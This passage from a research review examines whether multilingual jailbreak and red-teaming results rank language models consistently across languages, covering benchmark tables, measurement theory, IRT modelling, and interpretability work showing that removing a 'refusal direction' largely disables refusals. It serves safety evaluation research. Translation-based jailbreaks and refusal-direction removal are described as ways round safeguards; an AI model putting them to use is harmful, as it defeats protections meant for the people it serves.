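| Kimi K2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
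| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

With English removed, the bottom three no longer keep their places. DeepSeek V3.2 moves ahead of Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Flash drops level with DeepSeek R1. The top of the table and the last place don't change. Kendall's tau between the English and non-English scores is 0.66 for these 12 models. Including the two filtered models raises it to 0.75 but adds no information about how any model behaves.

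The ranking was stable at its ends because most leads there were too large to overturn. Between English and the other languages, the models' score changes ranged from a gain of 0.04 to a loss of 0.16, so no lead larger than 0.20 could have been overturned. In English, Haiku led every model except Grok by more than 0.20, and Mistral Large trailed every other model by more than 0.20.

The seven models from Qwen to GPT-4o scored within 0.11 of each other in English, and their order in English barely predicts their order in other languages. Of their 21 pairs, 12 keep their order and 9 reverse, a tau of 0.14. Many of these reversals mean little, since a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on 670 prompts could easily be chance. But Flash beat GPT-4o by 0.09 in English and trailed it by 0.08 in other languages, and its English lead of 0.16 over DeepSeek V3.2 became a deficit of 0.04. A developer who used the English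 scores to choose a model for Brazil or Japan could reasonably have picked Flash over GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3.2.

*AIR-BENCH Live* also supports the view indirectly, through a comparison in which the prompts changed but the language did not. All the models also took the benchmark's 2024 edition in English, with the same grader. Tau between the old and new English prompts is 0.55 for the same 12 models. Kimi K2, for example, ranked second among them on the old prompts and seventh on the new ones.

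Replacing the English prompts with new English ones therefore changed the ranking at least as much as translating them did. The two changes aren't equivalent, because translation keeps the content of each prompt. Still, anyone who accepts an English ranking even though it depends on which English prompts were chosen has little reason to treat a shift of this size between languages as a special problem. The same figure also means that the English ranking was only a rough guide.

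### Prompts with images in English and Mexican Spanish

An order that appears in pooled results may not hold in each language. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four models that accept text and images on 363 jailbreak scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated the prompts into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked them. Nine native speakers of each language then rated the answers for harm on a five-point scale, and any rating above the lowest counted as a successful attack.

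When results from both languages are pooled, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most resistant model, with an attack success rate of 11.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 14.7%, Qwen Omni at 33.4% and Pixtral Large, made by the French company Mistral, at 41.2%. The rates for each language, in percent, are below.

| Model | English | Spanish | English, text only | Spanish, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
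| GPT-5 | 18.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2 | 35.6 | 30.5 | 36.4 |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5 | 32.0 | 55.4 | 33.3 |

The pooled order is the same as the English order. In Spanish, Claude and GPT-5 are level, and Pixtral is slightly safer than Qwen. Pixtral ranks last in the pooled results only because it trails Qwen in English by much more than it leads in Spanish. Kendall's tau between the two languages is 0.33, since two of the six pairs of models change order.

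In one of those two reversals, Claude and GPT-5 differ by 0.2 points overall in Spanish, which is a tie. In the other, Pixtral leads Qwen in Spanish by 3.6 points, or about 26 of the 726 answers each model gave. Ford and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that this second reversal is real. But their statistical model has no term for the individual answer, so nine ratings of one harmful answer count almost like nine separate failures, which makes small gaps look more certain than they are. It is safer to conclude that Pixtral caught up with Qwen than that it overtook it.

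Even so, Qwen's 19-point English lead disappeared in a language with hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of training text. Under a jailbreak that Atil and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-4o by 15 points in English but trailed by 39 in Turkish. Both results count against any rule that a wide enough English lead will hold in other languages.

However, the same two models are stronger in both languages, so a developer could have used either language to rule out the weaker pair. The smallest gap between a stronger and a weaker model is 13 points in English, between GPT-5 and Qwen, and almost 21 points in Spanish, between Claude and Pixtral. The division also seems to last across model generations. Each model's predecessor was given the same tests in English, and the predecessors ranked in the same order by developer, from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 62.4% for Pixtral 12B.

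### When a small average gap hides large ones

Arguments for a stable order often rely on averages over models or languages, but large changes in opposite directions can cancel in an average. If one model gets 10 points worse in Swahili and another gets 10 points better, the average change is zero, but the gap between them shifts by 20 points.

There is evidence that switching from English to another language makes some models less safe and others safer. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 61 model configurations on MultiJail and found that English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 of them, depending on the baseline language. Averaging the results of those configurations with results from ones that are safest in English would shrink the average gap between languages, even though no configuration would be more consistent.

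The same paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between estimates of model safety from versions of its analysis with different baseline languages. This doesn't show that the order of models is stable across languages, because it doesn't compare rankings of the models in different languages.

Averages over languages can hide reversals too, as they did for Apertus-v1.5 and Gemma. Lee and colleagues averaged results over three low-resource languages to calculate their gaps, so a gap of zero could combine a worse result in Bengali with a better one in Javanese. Strong models' results also vary by language. *IndicSafe* (2026) found Grok 3 to be 85% consistent across South Asian languages, but its share of safe answers still varied noticeably, as did those of GPT-4o-Mini and Claude Sonnet.

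### Models too safe to rank

A small gap between languages means less when a model rarely fails. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts in high-resource languages, its rate in other languages can be at most 1 point lower, and if the test is too easy, it won't be much higher either. The tiny gaps for GPT-5.2 and the Claude models may therefore show only that old prompts seldom work on them in any language. MultiJail dates from 2023, and *AIR-BENCH Live* replaced its 2024 prompts because fixed prompts become less able to distinguish between models as developers adapt to them.

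Anthropic's own figures show that the order of models means little near the top of the scale. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the share of harmful requests that five Claude models handled harmlessly, pooled over Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message), the shares ranged from 94.7% for Fable 5.1 to 97.1% for Mythos 5. Adding the instructions from Anthropic's consumer app raised Fable 5.1 to 99.53%, which moved it from last place to a statistical tie with Fable 5 for first, with no change in the languages tested.

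Anthropic does not report results for each language separately. A failure rate of about 3% across seven languages could mean 3% in each, or none in six and about 20% in the seventh. That difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing a model for Hindi speakers.

A model that almost never fails in any language tested is still a good choice, even if nobody can say whether it ranks first or third. Among the open models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B had failure rates below 2.5% in Amharic, Basque and Bengali, while Olmo's ranged from 7.8% to 25.1%. The two safest models can't be ranked against each other with much confidence, but both are clearly safer than Olmo in those languages.

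### From a few widely spoken languages to the rest

Most of the evidence for a stable order comes from languages with plenty of training text. *AIR-BENCH Live* covers Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and Ford and colleagues tested only Spanish. Applying their results to Yoruba or Gujarati assumes that models which react similarly to the tested languages will also react similarly to languages with less training text.

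*Lost in Translation?* (2026) suggests that safety results may not hold across languages. It reports refusal rates above 80% for French, German and Spanish, close to the English level, while refusals in Indian languages fell by more than half and attack success rates in Gujarati and Kannada were four to five times as high. But the European figures come from an earlier study of larger models, so the contrast mixes differences between languages with differences between models. The paper calls the comparison indicative.

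A test of six models in Nigeria's languages gives more direct evidence. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by 7 points. That 30-point difference is enough to overturn almost any safety lead GPT-4o Mini might have had over Gemini in English. Aya 101, an open model built for many languages, had the largest fall, 35 points, which the paper attributes to poor comprehension of Yoruba and not to greater safety. The changes for Aya and GPT-4o Mini differ by 58 points, three times the widest spread in the MultiJail repeat.

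## The view that current scores cannot be compared across languages

A lower attack success rate does not always mean a safer model, as with Aya 101 in Yoruba. The rate depends on the model's safety, how hard the prompts are to resist, how the language affects the prompts, and who grades the answers. The third view holds that until researchers separate these influences, raw rates cannot show whether a ranking stayed the same or reversed when the language changed.

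The view is right about many comparisons, but it goes too far for a common kind of test, in which every model gets the same prompts. Several of these influences then affect all the models alike, so they cannot change the models' ranking.

### Measurement invariance

The idea behind the view comes from educational and psychological testing. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same quantity on the same scale in every group that takes it. In a multilingual safety test, the languages play the part of the groups. Invariance then means that two equally safe models have the same chance of answering a prompt safely, whichever language each of them gets it in:

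P(safe answer | safety, language) = P(safe answer | safety)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside AI. Children's scores on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test may not be comparable if some of the children don't speak the language of the test. A low score could then come from low ability or from not understanding the questions, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

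A failure of invariance can invalidate comparisons of scores across languages without invalidating comparisons of rankings. Suppose that translation into Swahili accidentally makes a fifth of the prompts harmless. Every model's attack success rate falls, and it would be wrong to conclude that the models are safer in Swahili than in English. But all of them still face the same Swahili prompts, so the model with the fewest harmful answers is still the safest on those prompts. Rankings can be compared without a common scale across languages, as long as the test in each language is fair to every model. A test is unfair when something distorts the models' scores unequally, such as a grader that often misreads one model's answers.

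### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova's team at Microsoft asked when attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another or one attack stronger than another. Their argument also applies to comparisons across languages, though that was not their subject. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among patients in general.

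Their first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities must be comparable. For example, a doctor couldn't conclude that one treatment is better than another because its two-year survival rate is higher than the other's three-year rate. The second condition, measurement validity, is that the rates must measure those probabilities accurately. A confidence interval covers only chance variation, so it can't show that either condition is met.

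Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%, did not meet the first condition. The attack that scored 89% collected 392 answers to each prompt and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the other attack got a single answer. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392). When the team sent plain harmful prompts to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random, 83% of the prompts worked at least once. The best jailbreak in another team's large comparison had reached 88% on that model, although with a different grader.

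The number of tries per prompt can also reverse the ranking of two models within one language. Suppose model A always answers 20% of the prompts harmfully and never the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of answering any prompt harmfully. With one try per prompt, B looks safer, because it answers about 10% of prompts harmfully against A's 20%. With ten tries, A stays at 20%, but B gives at least one harmful answer to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of the prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found more prompts with unpredictable results like B's in low-resource languages than in English, so a test that allows many tries will tend to widen the gap between languages.

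The second condition can fail because of the prompts. One widely used set contains ten "harmful" prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering the other two would not violate it. MultiJail has a milder form of this problem, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the set's 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless based on their wording. Refusing such prompts improves a model's score without making anyone safer.

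It can also fail because of the grader. If *p* is the true share of harmful answers, the expected result is:

expected ASR = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates of harmful answers are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the grader has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

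Changing the grader has reversed the ranking of two models even when the language stayed the same. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time when a simple set of rules graded the answers. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

This part of the argument is the most damaging for rankings, because a grader can judge one model's responses more accurately than another's even when both models get identical prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each model. A multilingual ranking would need that figure for each model in each language, because a grader that is equally accurate for two models in English may not be in Swahili. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the same distinction to a group of attacks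 that includes translation, and separates choices about the number of attempts from questions about the grader's accuracy.

### Separating the model from the prompt and the language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* takes up this argument and tries to estimate each influence separately. It uses item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of each question together. In this case the test-takers are language models, the questions are harmful prompts and the ability is safety. The probability that model *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L* is:

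P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative numbers approach 0%. The terms are:

| Term | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ_j | Model | The model's basic level of safety |
| δ_jL | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in language *L* |
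| β_i | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to resist in English |
| γ_L | Language | How much harder all prompts are in language *L* |
| τ_iL | Prompt and language | How much harder this prompt is in language *L*, beyond the general effect |
| α_i | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The first inner bracket is the model's safety in language *L*, and the second is the prompt's difficulty in that language. If they are equal, the model has an even chance of answering safely. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there, leaving only α, β and θ.

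A nonzero τ means that measurement invariance fails for a single prompt, which test researchers call differential item functioning. The share of prompts the study examined that were harder than the language's general effect would explain was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages. The largest τ values were concentrated in prompts about physical crimes such as theft.

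Answers alone cannot fully separate these terms. If every model became one unit less safe in Swahili, the probabilities would be the same as if every Swahili prompt became one unit harder. A general rise in difficulty could appear either in γ or in every prompt's τ. To separate the two, the study used 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. It also assumed that τ was small for most other prompts.

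### The one term that can reverse two models

This ambiguity does not affect the order of the models. Suppose models A and B get the same prompt in the same language. They share α, β, γ and τ, so when B's value inside σ is subtracted from A's, the difficulty terms cancel:

α_i [(θ_A + δ_AL) − (θ_B + δ_BL)]

As long as α is positive, A has the better chance of answering safely whenever θ_A + δ_AL is larger than θ_B + δ_BL. In the study's estimates, α ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, so it was positive for every prompt. If A is the safer model in English, the order reverses in language *L* only when:

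δ_BL − δ_AL > θ_A − θ_B

This has the same form as the earlier condition for attack success rates. The model with the higher θ + δ has the better chance on every prompt, so it also has the better average chance across all prompts. Raw attack success rates on a shared set of prompts should therefore rank the models in the same order as θ + δ, apart from random variation.

The study's own comparison supports this. Within each language, its IRT ranking and the raw ranking had an agreement score above 0.90, where 1 is perfect. When the raw ranking used rates averaged over all ten languages and the IRT ranking used only θ, agreement fell to 0.81, and 43% of the configurations differed by at least ten places between the two rankings. Those two rankings measure different things, since θ leaves out how each model changes from language to language.

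If the equation is right, hard prompts, hard languages and bad translations cannot by themselves reverse a ranking when both models get the same prompts. A reversal too large to be chance and not caused by the grader is evidence that the language affected the two models differently. This answers the third view's objection to many of the raw reversals, including the one between the two Llama-3.1 models in Turkish.

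The objection is stronger against claims about how much safety a model lost. In this hypothetical example, α is 1, β is 0, and γ for Swahili is 1. Model A has a θ of 4, and model B has a θ of 2.

| | ASR of A | ASR of B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Swahili, δ zero for both models | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| Swahili, δ of −2.5 for A only | 37.8% | 26.9% |

In the second row, the language affects both models equally on the IRT scale, but B's rate rises by 15 points and A's by only 3. This is because B starts closer to the middle of the curve, where a given change in difficulty has a larger effect. A reader could easily mistake B's larger rise for a sign that its safeguards transfer badly to Swahili. In the third row, A has a real weakness in Swahili, and the order reverses.

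All this depends on treating safety as a single quantity, so the equation has no term for a model that resists most prompts but is weak against one type. The simplification fits MultiJail well. A factor analysis, which looks for separate patterns in the answers, found one main pattern 7.4 times as strong as the next, well above the study's minimum of 3. The ratio was only 3.3 on a second test set, XSafety.

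A single value of θ + δ for each model fits jailbreaks less well. In Atil and colleagues' Turkish tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was safer than GPT-4o under a formal-logic jailbreak but much less safe under another. No single value for each model could produce both results, so a ranking from one type of attack may not hold for another, even in the same language.

### Models that are least safe in English

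The IRT study based its estimates on about 1.9 million answers. It tested 61 model configurations, each a model at a particular setting for how random its answers are, and collected ten answers from each configuration to every MultiJail prompt in all ten languages. The models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, which the study classes as closed models. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. The study counted refusals and vague answers of no practical use as safe, and left invalid answers (0.7%) out of its statistical model.

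English was the least safe language by raw attack success rate for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all 4 for DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 for Claude. Grok's average rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. Excluding answers that showed the model had not understood the prompt changed Grok's rates by less than 1 percentage point. Most of the difference between the two languages came from the versions of Grok that answer without reasoning first, whose rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions.

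The estimates of δ had opposite signs in different model families. On average, GPT and Claude were less safe outside English, while Grok and DeepSeek were safer. This model-by-language interaction directly supports the first view's claim that models react differently to the same language.

However, a model can be least safe in English and still keep the same rank in other languages. The non-reasoning Grok configurations had the lowest θ, with a mean of −0.36 compared with 0.92 across all configurations. They were safer in Bengali than in English, which brought them closer to the others but probably not past many of them. Their Bengali rate of 18.8% was still high compared with the GPT configurations, whose averages over the ten languages ranged from 4.2% to 6.6%.

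The team tested 53 configurations on XSafety, after technical errors ruled out eight Gemini ones, and English was again the least safe language for 22. But eight Grok configurations had dropped out of this group and eight GPT ones had joined it. XSafety uses different prompts from MultiJail, and six of its ten languages are not in MultiJail. The pattern is therefore not limited to Grok or to one test set, but a model that is least safe in English on one set may not be on another.

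### How reliable the estimates are

The 61 configurations come from 16 models, each at up to four settings, so they are not independent. The 16 Grok configurations, for example, come from four versions of Grok. Different settings of the same model had almost the same estimated safety. Their θ values differed by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for pairs of different models with similar attack success rates.

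The team therefore repeated the analysis with one configuration per model. English was least safe for 6 of the 16 models, or 37.5%, close to the original 36.1%, and no model moved more than one place in the safety ranking. The result holds up, but it is based on only six models, four of which are versions of Grok.

The estimates are stable. When the team split the answers into two halves and fitted the equation to each, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.995 for θ, 0.985 for β and 0.904 for τ. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude or Gemini as the grader changed the attack success rates of three test models by up to 3.8 points but left the models in the same order. This stability rules out random noise as the main explanation, but not a bias that affects both halves, such as a grader that is consistently too lenient in Javanese.

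A stricter test is whether the equation can predict answers that were not used to fit it. The study scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full equation scored 0.94 when a random fifth of the data was hidden and 0.875 when a whole language was hidden. A model's general safety and a prompt's general difficulty therefore carry over considerably to a new language, which favors the second view. But a high score depends mostly on separating easy prompts from hard ones and very safe models from unsafe ones, so two models with similar safety could still swap ranks. When a whole model family was hidden, the equation scored 0.834, slightly worse than predicting from how other models had done on the same prompt in the same language (0.863).

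The anchor prompts are the weakest part of the method. The usual procedures for choosing anchors either found none or found prompts too similar in difficulty to be useful, so the team devised its own and tested it on simulated data. When a quarter of the prompts were skewed in a realistic mixture of directions, 9% of the chosen anchors were bad, compared with 25% for a random choice. When half of the prompts were skewed in the same direction, 60% were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. Bad anchors would distort the estimates of how hard each language is, but they would affect a ranking of models much less, because all the models share that error. Poor translation also has a limited effect, explaining only about 1% of the variation in τ.

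The study does not report how many pairs of models changed places, but its estimates allow a rough calculation. The standard deviation is 0.70 for θ and 0.38 for δ. If both have a bell-shaped distribution and are unrelated, the chance that a random pair reverses between English and another language is:

arctan(0.38/0.70) / π ≈ 0.16

About one pair of models in six would swap places, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.68. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, the tau between the English and non-English scores of 12 models was almost the same, at 0.66. Under the same assumptions, two models 0.2 apart on the θ scale would swap places about 36% of the time, and two models 1.0 apart about 3% of the time.

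These figures are approximate. The spread of δ includes shifts that all models share, which makes the estimate too high, while Grok's combination of low θ and positive δ makes the estimate too low. Still, the figures suggest that the first two views are compatible, because changing the language often reorders models that are close together but rarely those that are far apart.

### Ten models in 79 languages

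The way results are analyzed can also reverse safety rankings. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To separate the effect of translation from failures that already exist in English, the study measures a bypass rate, which counts an unsafe answer to a translated prompt only if the model's English answer was safe.

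Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The risk was concentrated in certain language families, and this pattern was broadly the same for all ten models. Migone warns that translation defects could explain part of the pattern. The differences between models within this pattern were statistically significant and persisted under every control in the study, which is further evidence that the effect of language depends on the model.

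Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone applied the English condition in three ways, although all three estimate the same quantity from the same model answers. A ranking by bypass rate can therefore depend on a choice that many readers would never notice. A change of rank can be as small as one place, so the count alone does not show how much the order moved.

An invented example, with invented ways of applying the condition, shows how this can happen. Two models get 100 prompts, of which 60 are easy to resist and 40 are hard. In English, model A answers all 100 safely. Model B answers the 60 easy prompts and 10 of the hard ones safely but fails on the other 30. In Swahili, they give these numbers of harmful answers:

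| Prompts | Harmful answers from A | Harmful answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy prompts | 6 | 9 |
| 10 hard prompts that both resisted in English | 5 | 6 |
| 30 hard prompts that only A resisted in English | 15 | 30 |

The same answers give several different scores:

| Way of scoring | A | B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that the model itself resisted in English | 26.0% | 21.4% | B |
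| Prompts that both models resisted in English | 15.7% | 21.4% | A |
| The model's own resisted prompts, reweighted to 60% easy and 40% hard | 26.0% | 33.0% | A |
| All 100 prompts, with no English condition | 26.0% | 45.0% | A |

B gives more harmful answers than A in every group of prompts, yet the first method makes B look safer. This is because it removes the 30 hard prompts that B failed in English from B's score but leaves them in A's. The second and third methods correct for this by comparing the models on the same prompts or on the same mix of easy and hard ones.

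Randomness is another problem for any score of this type. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer to each prompt in every language. Among the prompts it answers safely in English, it will fail on 20% in Swahili, so its bypass rate is 20% even though the language had no effect. Asking each English prompt again would reveal this, because 20% of the second English answers would also be harmful.

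Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual AI training data and safety evaluations, issued a press release for a similar test, filed under Migone's name. The company benefits if developers believe that English testing is not enough, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of the bypass rates. It is less of a reason to doubt that the ranking is unstable, because instability makes such scores harder to sell as a guide to the best model.

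Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes an earlier test of ten models in 79 languages. The unsafe rates of some models with strong English safeguards rose by 20 to 25 points in low-resource languages. The smallest rises, below 6 points, came from models that were unsafe in every language. Ranking the models by how little their rates rose would therefore have been misleading, because it would have put those unsafe models first.

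Bypass rates help a developer measure how much protection translation removes. But someone choosing a model for Swahili speakers needs to know how often each candidate gives harmful answers in Swahili, including to prompts that would also get harmful answers in English.

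## Why the same change of language affects models differently

A change of language can reverse the safety ranking of two models only if it affects them differently, as when Grok became safer outside English and GPT less safe. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Translation may stop a jailbreak from working if it depends on its English wording. A model may be more cautious with any prompt in a particular language, or it may detect that a Swahili request is harmful and still not refuse. It may also detect more easily in some languages that it is taking a safety test, or its safety training may have been mostly in English. Researchers have tested some of these explanations by changing the supposed cause and measuring the result. They have inferred others from patterns that more than one cause could produce.

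### Separating language from setting

The most detailed experiment is ROK-FORTRESS, which Lee and colleagues published in May 2026. It has 1,235 tasks about weapons, terrorism, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 565 mention no particular country and are in both English and Korean. The other 670 come in the four versions described earlier, which pair each language with an American or a Korean setting. Native Korean speakers translated the prompts and chose Korean counterparts for the American agencies, places and people.

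Every prompt has its own list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details that an answer might contain. Three language models vote on each question, and each question has a weight from 1 to 3 according to how dangerous the detail would be. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores:

harm score = 100 × (total weight of the questions answered yes) / (total weight of all the questions)

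If the questions have weights of 1, 2 and 3, and an answer contains only the details with weights 1 and 2, it scores 50. A model's overall score is the average of its answers' scores. The overall scores of the 14 models ranged from 6 to 51.

Switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. The language effect varied widely between models. Mistral Large 3's score fell by 28 points, while the scores of Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't fall. Qwen or Gemini could therefore lead Mistral by up to 28 points in English and lose that lead in Korean. The automatic graders probably didn't cause the drop, because human graders who checked 97 tasks also found lower scores in Korean for all five models they covered.

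For a few models, the effect of language also depended on the prompt's setting. K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, both from South Korean companies, gained 7 to 8 points less from the switch to Korean when the prompt was about Korea than when it was about the United States. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Korean language and Korean names may be overlapping cues, so adding one matters less when the other is already there. But HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open, which are also Korean, showed no such effect, so training for Korean users doesn't explain the difference between settings.

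### Taking the jailbreak away

The lower scores in Korean were unexpected, because earlier work had mostly found that translation makes models less safe. Lee and colleagues considered two explanations. Experts had refined many of the English prompts by trying them repeatedly on American models (Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama), so translation may have spoiled the wording that made them work. Alternatively, the models may treat Korean as a sign of risk and answer more cautiously regardless of the request. Some models refused up to about twice as many harmless prompts in Korean as in English, which suggests general caution.

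To tell these explanations apart, the team stripped the jailbreak text from all 1,235 prompts and gave the remaining direct requests, each one or two sentences long, to the same versions of the 14 models. The Korean advantage would disappear if translation had only spoiled the jailbreaks, but remain if a model was more cautious in Korean. The table gives the English score minus the Korean score, so a positive figure means models were safer in Korean.

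| Models | With jailbreaks (harm score) | Direct requests (compliance rate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about +10 | +0.9 |
| Five closed models | +4.0 | +4.5 |
| Five open models | +13.7 | −6.0 |

With direct requests, the average safety advantage in Korean almost vanished, but the open and closed models differed. All five open models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3) answered more of these requests in Korean than in English. In the jailbreak tests, the jailbreaks were less effective in translation, which had outweighed this weakness. The closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, kept their advantage in Korean on average.

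Switching to Korean can therefore move a model up or down the ranking, depending on the type of prompt. Relative to the closed models, the open models gained almost 10 points with jailbreaks but lost 10.5 points with direct requests.

The two columns use different measures, so the sign of each value is more informative than its size. The compliance rate counts any answer that at least partly addresses the request, while the harm score depends on what the answer contains. Some of the closed models also had among the lowest harm scores in English, so their scores had less room to fall.

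The experiment that removed the jailbreak text is good evidence that English-tuned wording causes part of the difference between models. The advantage that closed models kept after the removal suggests that they treat Korean as a sign of risk, but thorough safety training in Korean or a separate filter around the model could produce the same advantage.

Damage to a prompt's wording in translation doesn't explain every reversal either, because the jailbreak that reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 became more effective in some translations.

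Lee and colleagues also examined prompts that a model answered in one language and refused in the other. The model refused only in Korean in 711 cases and only in English in 336. Where its written reasoning was visible, the model identified the trick but complied anyway in about a third of the cases. This was more common when the harmful answer was in English (36.8%) than in Korean (20.5%). Another language model sorted these cases, and the comparison cannot establish a cause. But it suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, and that a change of language can affect whether one leads to the other.

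### A refusal signal shared across languages

Researchers can look for that link inside open models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called an activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. The pattern is a difference between two averages:

*r* = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

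This pattern works as a refusal signal. Removing it from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the refusal signal is the same in 14 languages, using machine-translated prompts and open models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Removing the English signal made the models comply with many more harmful requests in the other languages. In three of the models, removing signals calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also raised compliance, to around 90% or more in every language where the models normally refused. Adding the English signal reduced compliance, and Gemma-2-9B stopped complying with harmful requests altogether in most languages. The effect was weaker in Yoruba,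 where Gemma's compliance with harmful requests fell from 58% to 28%.

Models' safety rankings can change between languages even when the signal is shared. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and Qwen2.5-7B with 9.6%. Llama was the less safe of the two in Yoruba (82.9% against 74.0%) and Korean (29.2% against 23.4%). Adding or removing the signal shows what it does once it is present, but not how strongly a prompt activates it, which can differ between models and languages.

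Wang and colleagues trace the failures outside English to this step. In English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form clearly separate groups. In other languages the groups overlap more, and the harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse lie between them. Shifting the activations of refused prompts towards that middle region made the model comply with 20% to 70% of them, so a prompt's position affects whether the model refuses.

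But the study's measure of overlap does not track refusal closely. In Llama, the groups were better separated in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although Llama complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Overlap alone therefore can't explain why some languages are so much less safe.

### Little of the English signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in small open models. For each language *L*, they calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

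retained signal = 100 × [*r*(English) · *r*(*L*)] / [*r*(English) · *r*(English)]

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. A value of 100 means the signal is as strong as in English, 0 means it is absent, and a negative value means harmful prompts score lower on the English signal than harmless ones. The table gives the percentages for translated prompts at layer 16 of each model.

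| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. Localized prompts gave similarly low values, so the foreign setting of the translated prompts was not the main problem. The exception is Llama's value for Swahili, at 27.3%. Mistral's value for Swahili is negative, and a difference like this between models could reverse a ranking.

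Failure to understand the prompts does not fully explain the low values. Mistral gave at least one fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request. In Amharic, however, the models often produced garbled text, and Oppong and colleagues warn that the way models split Amharic words into pieces may distort the measurement. They measured the activations without changing them and describe their evidence as correlational.

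### How both findings can hold

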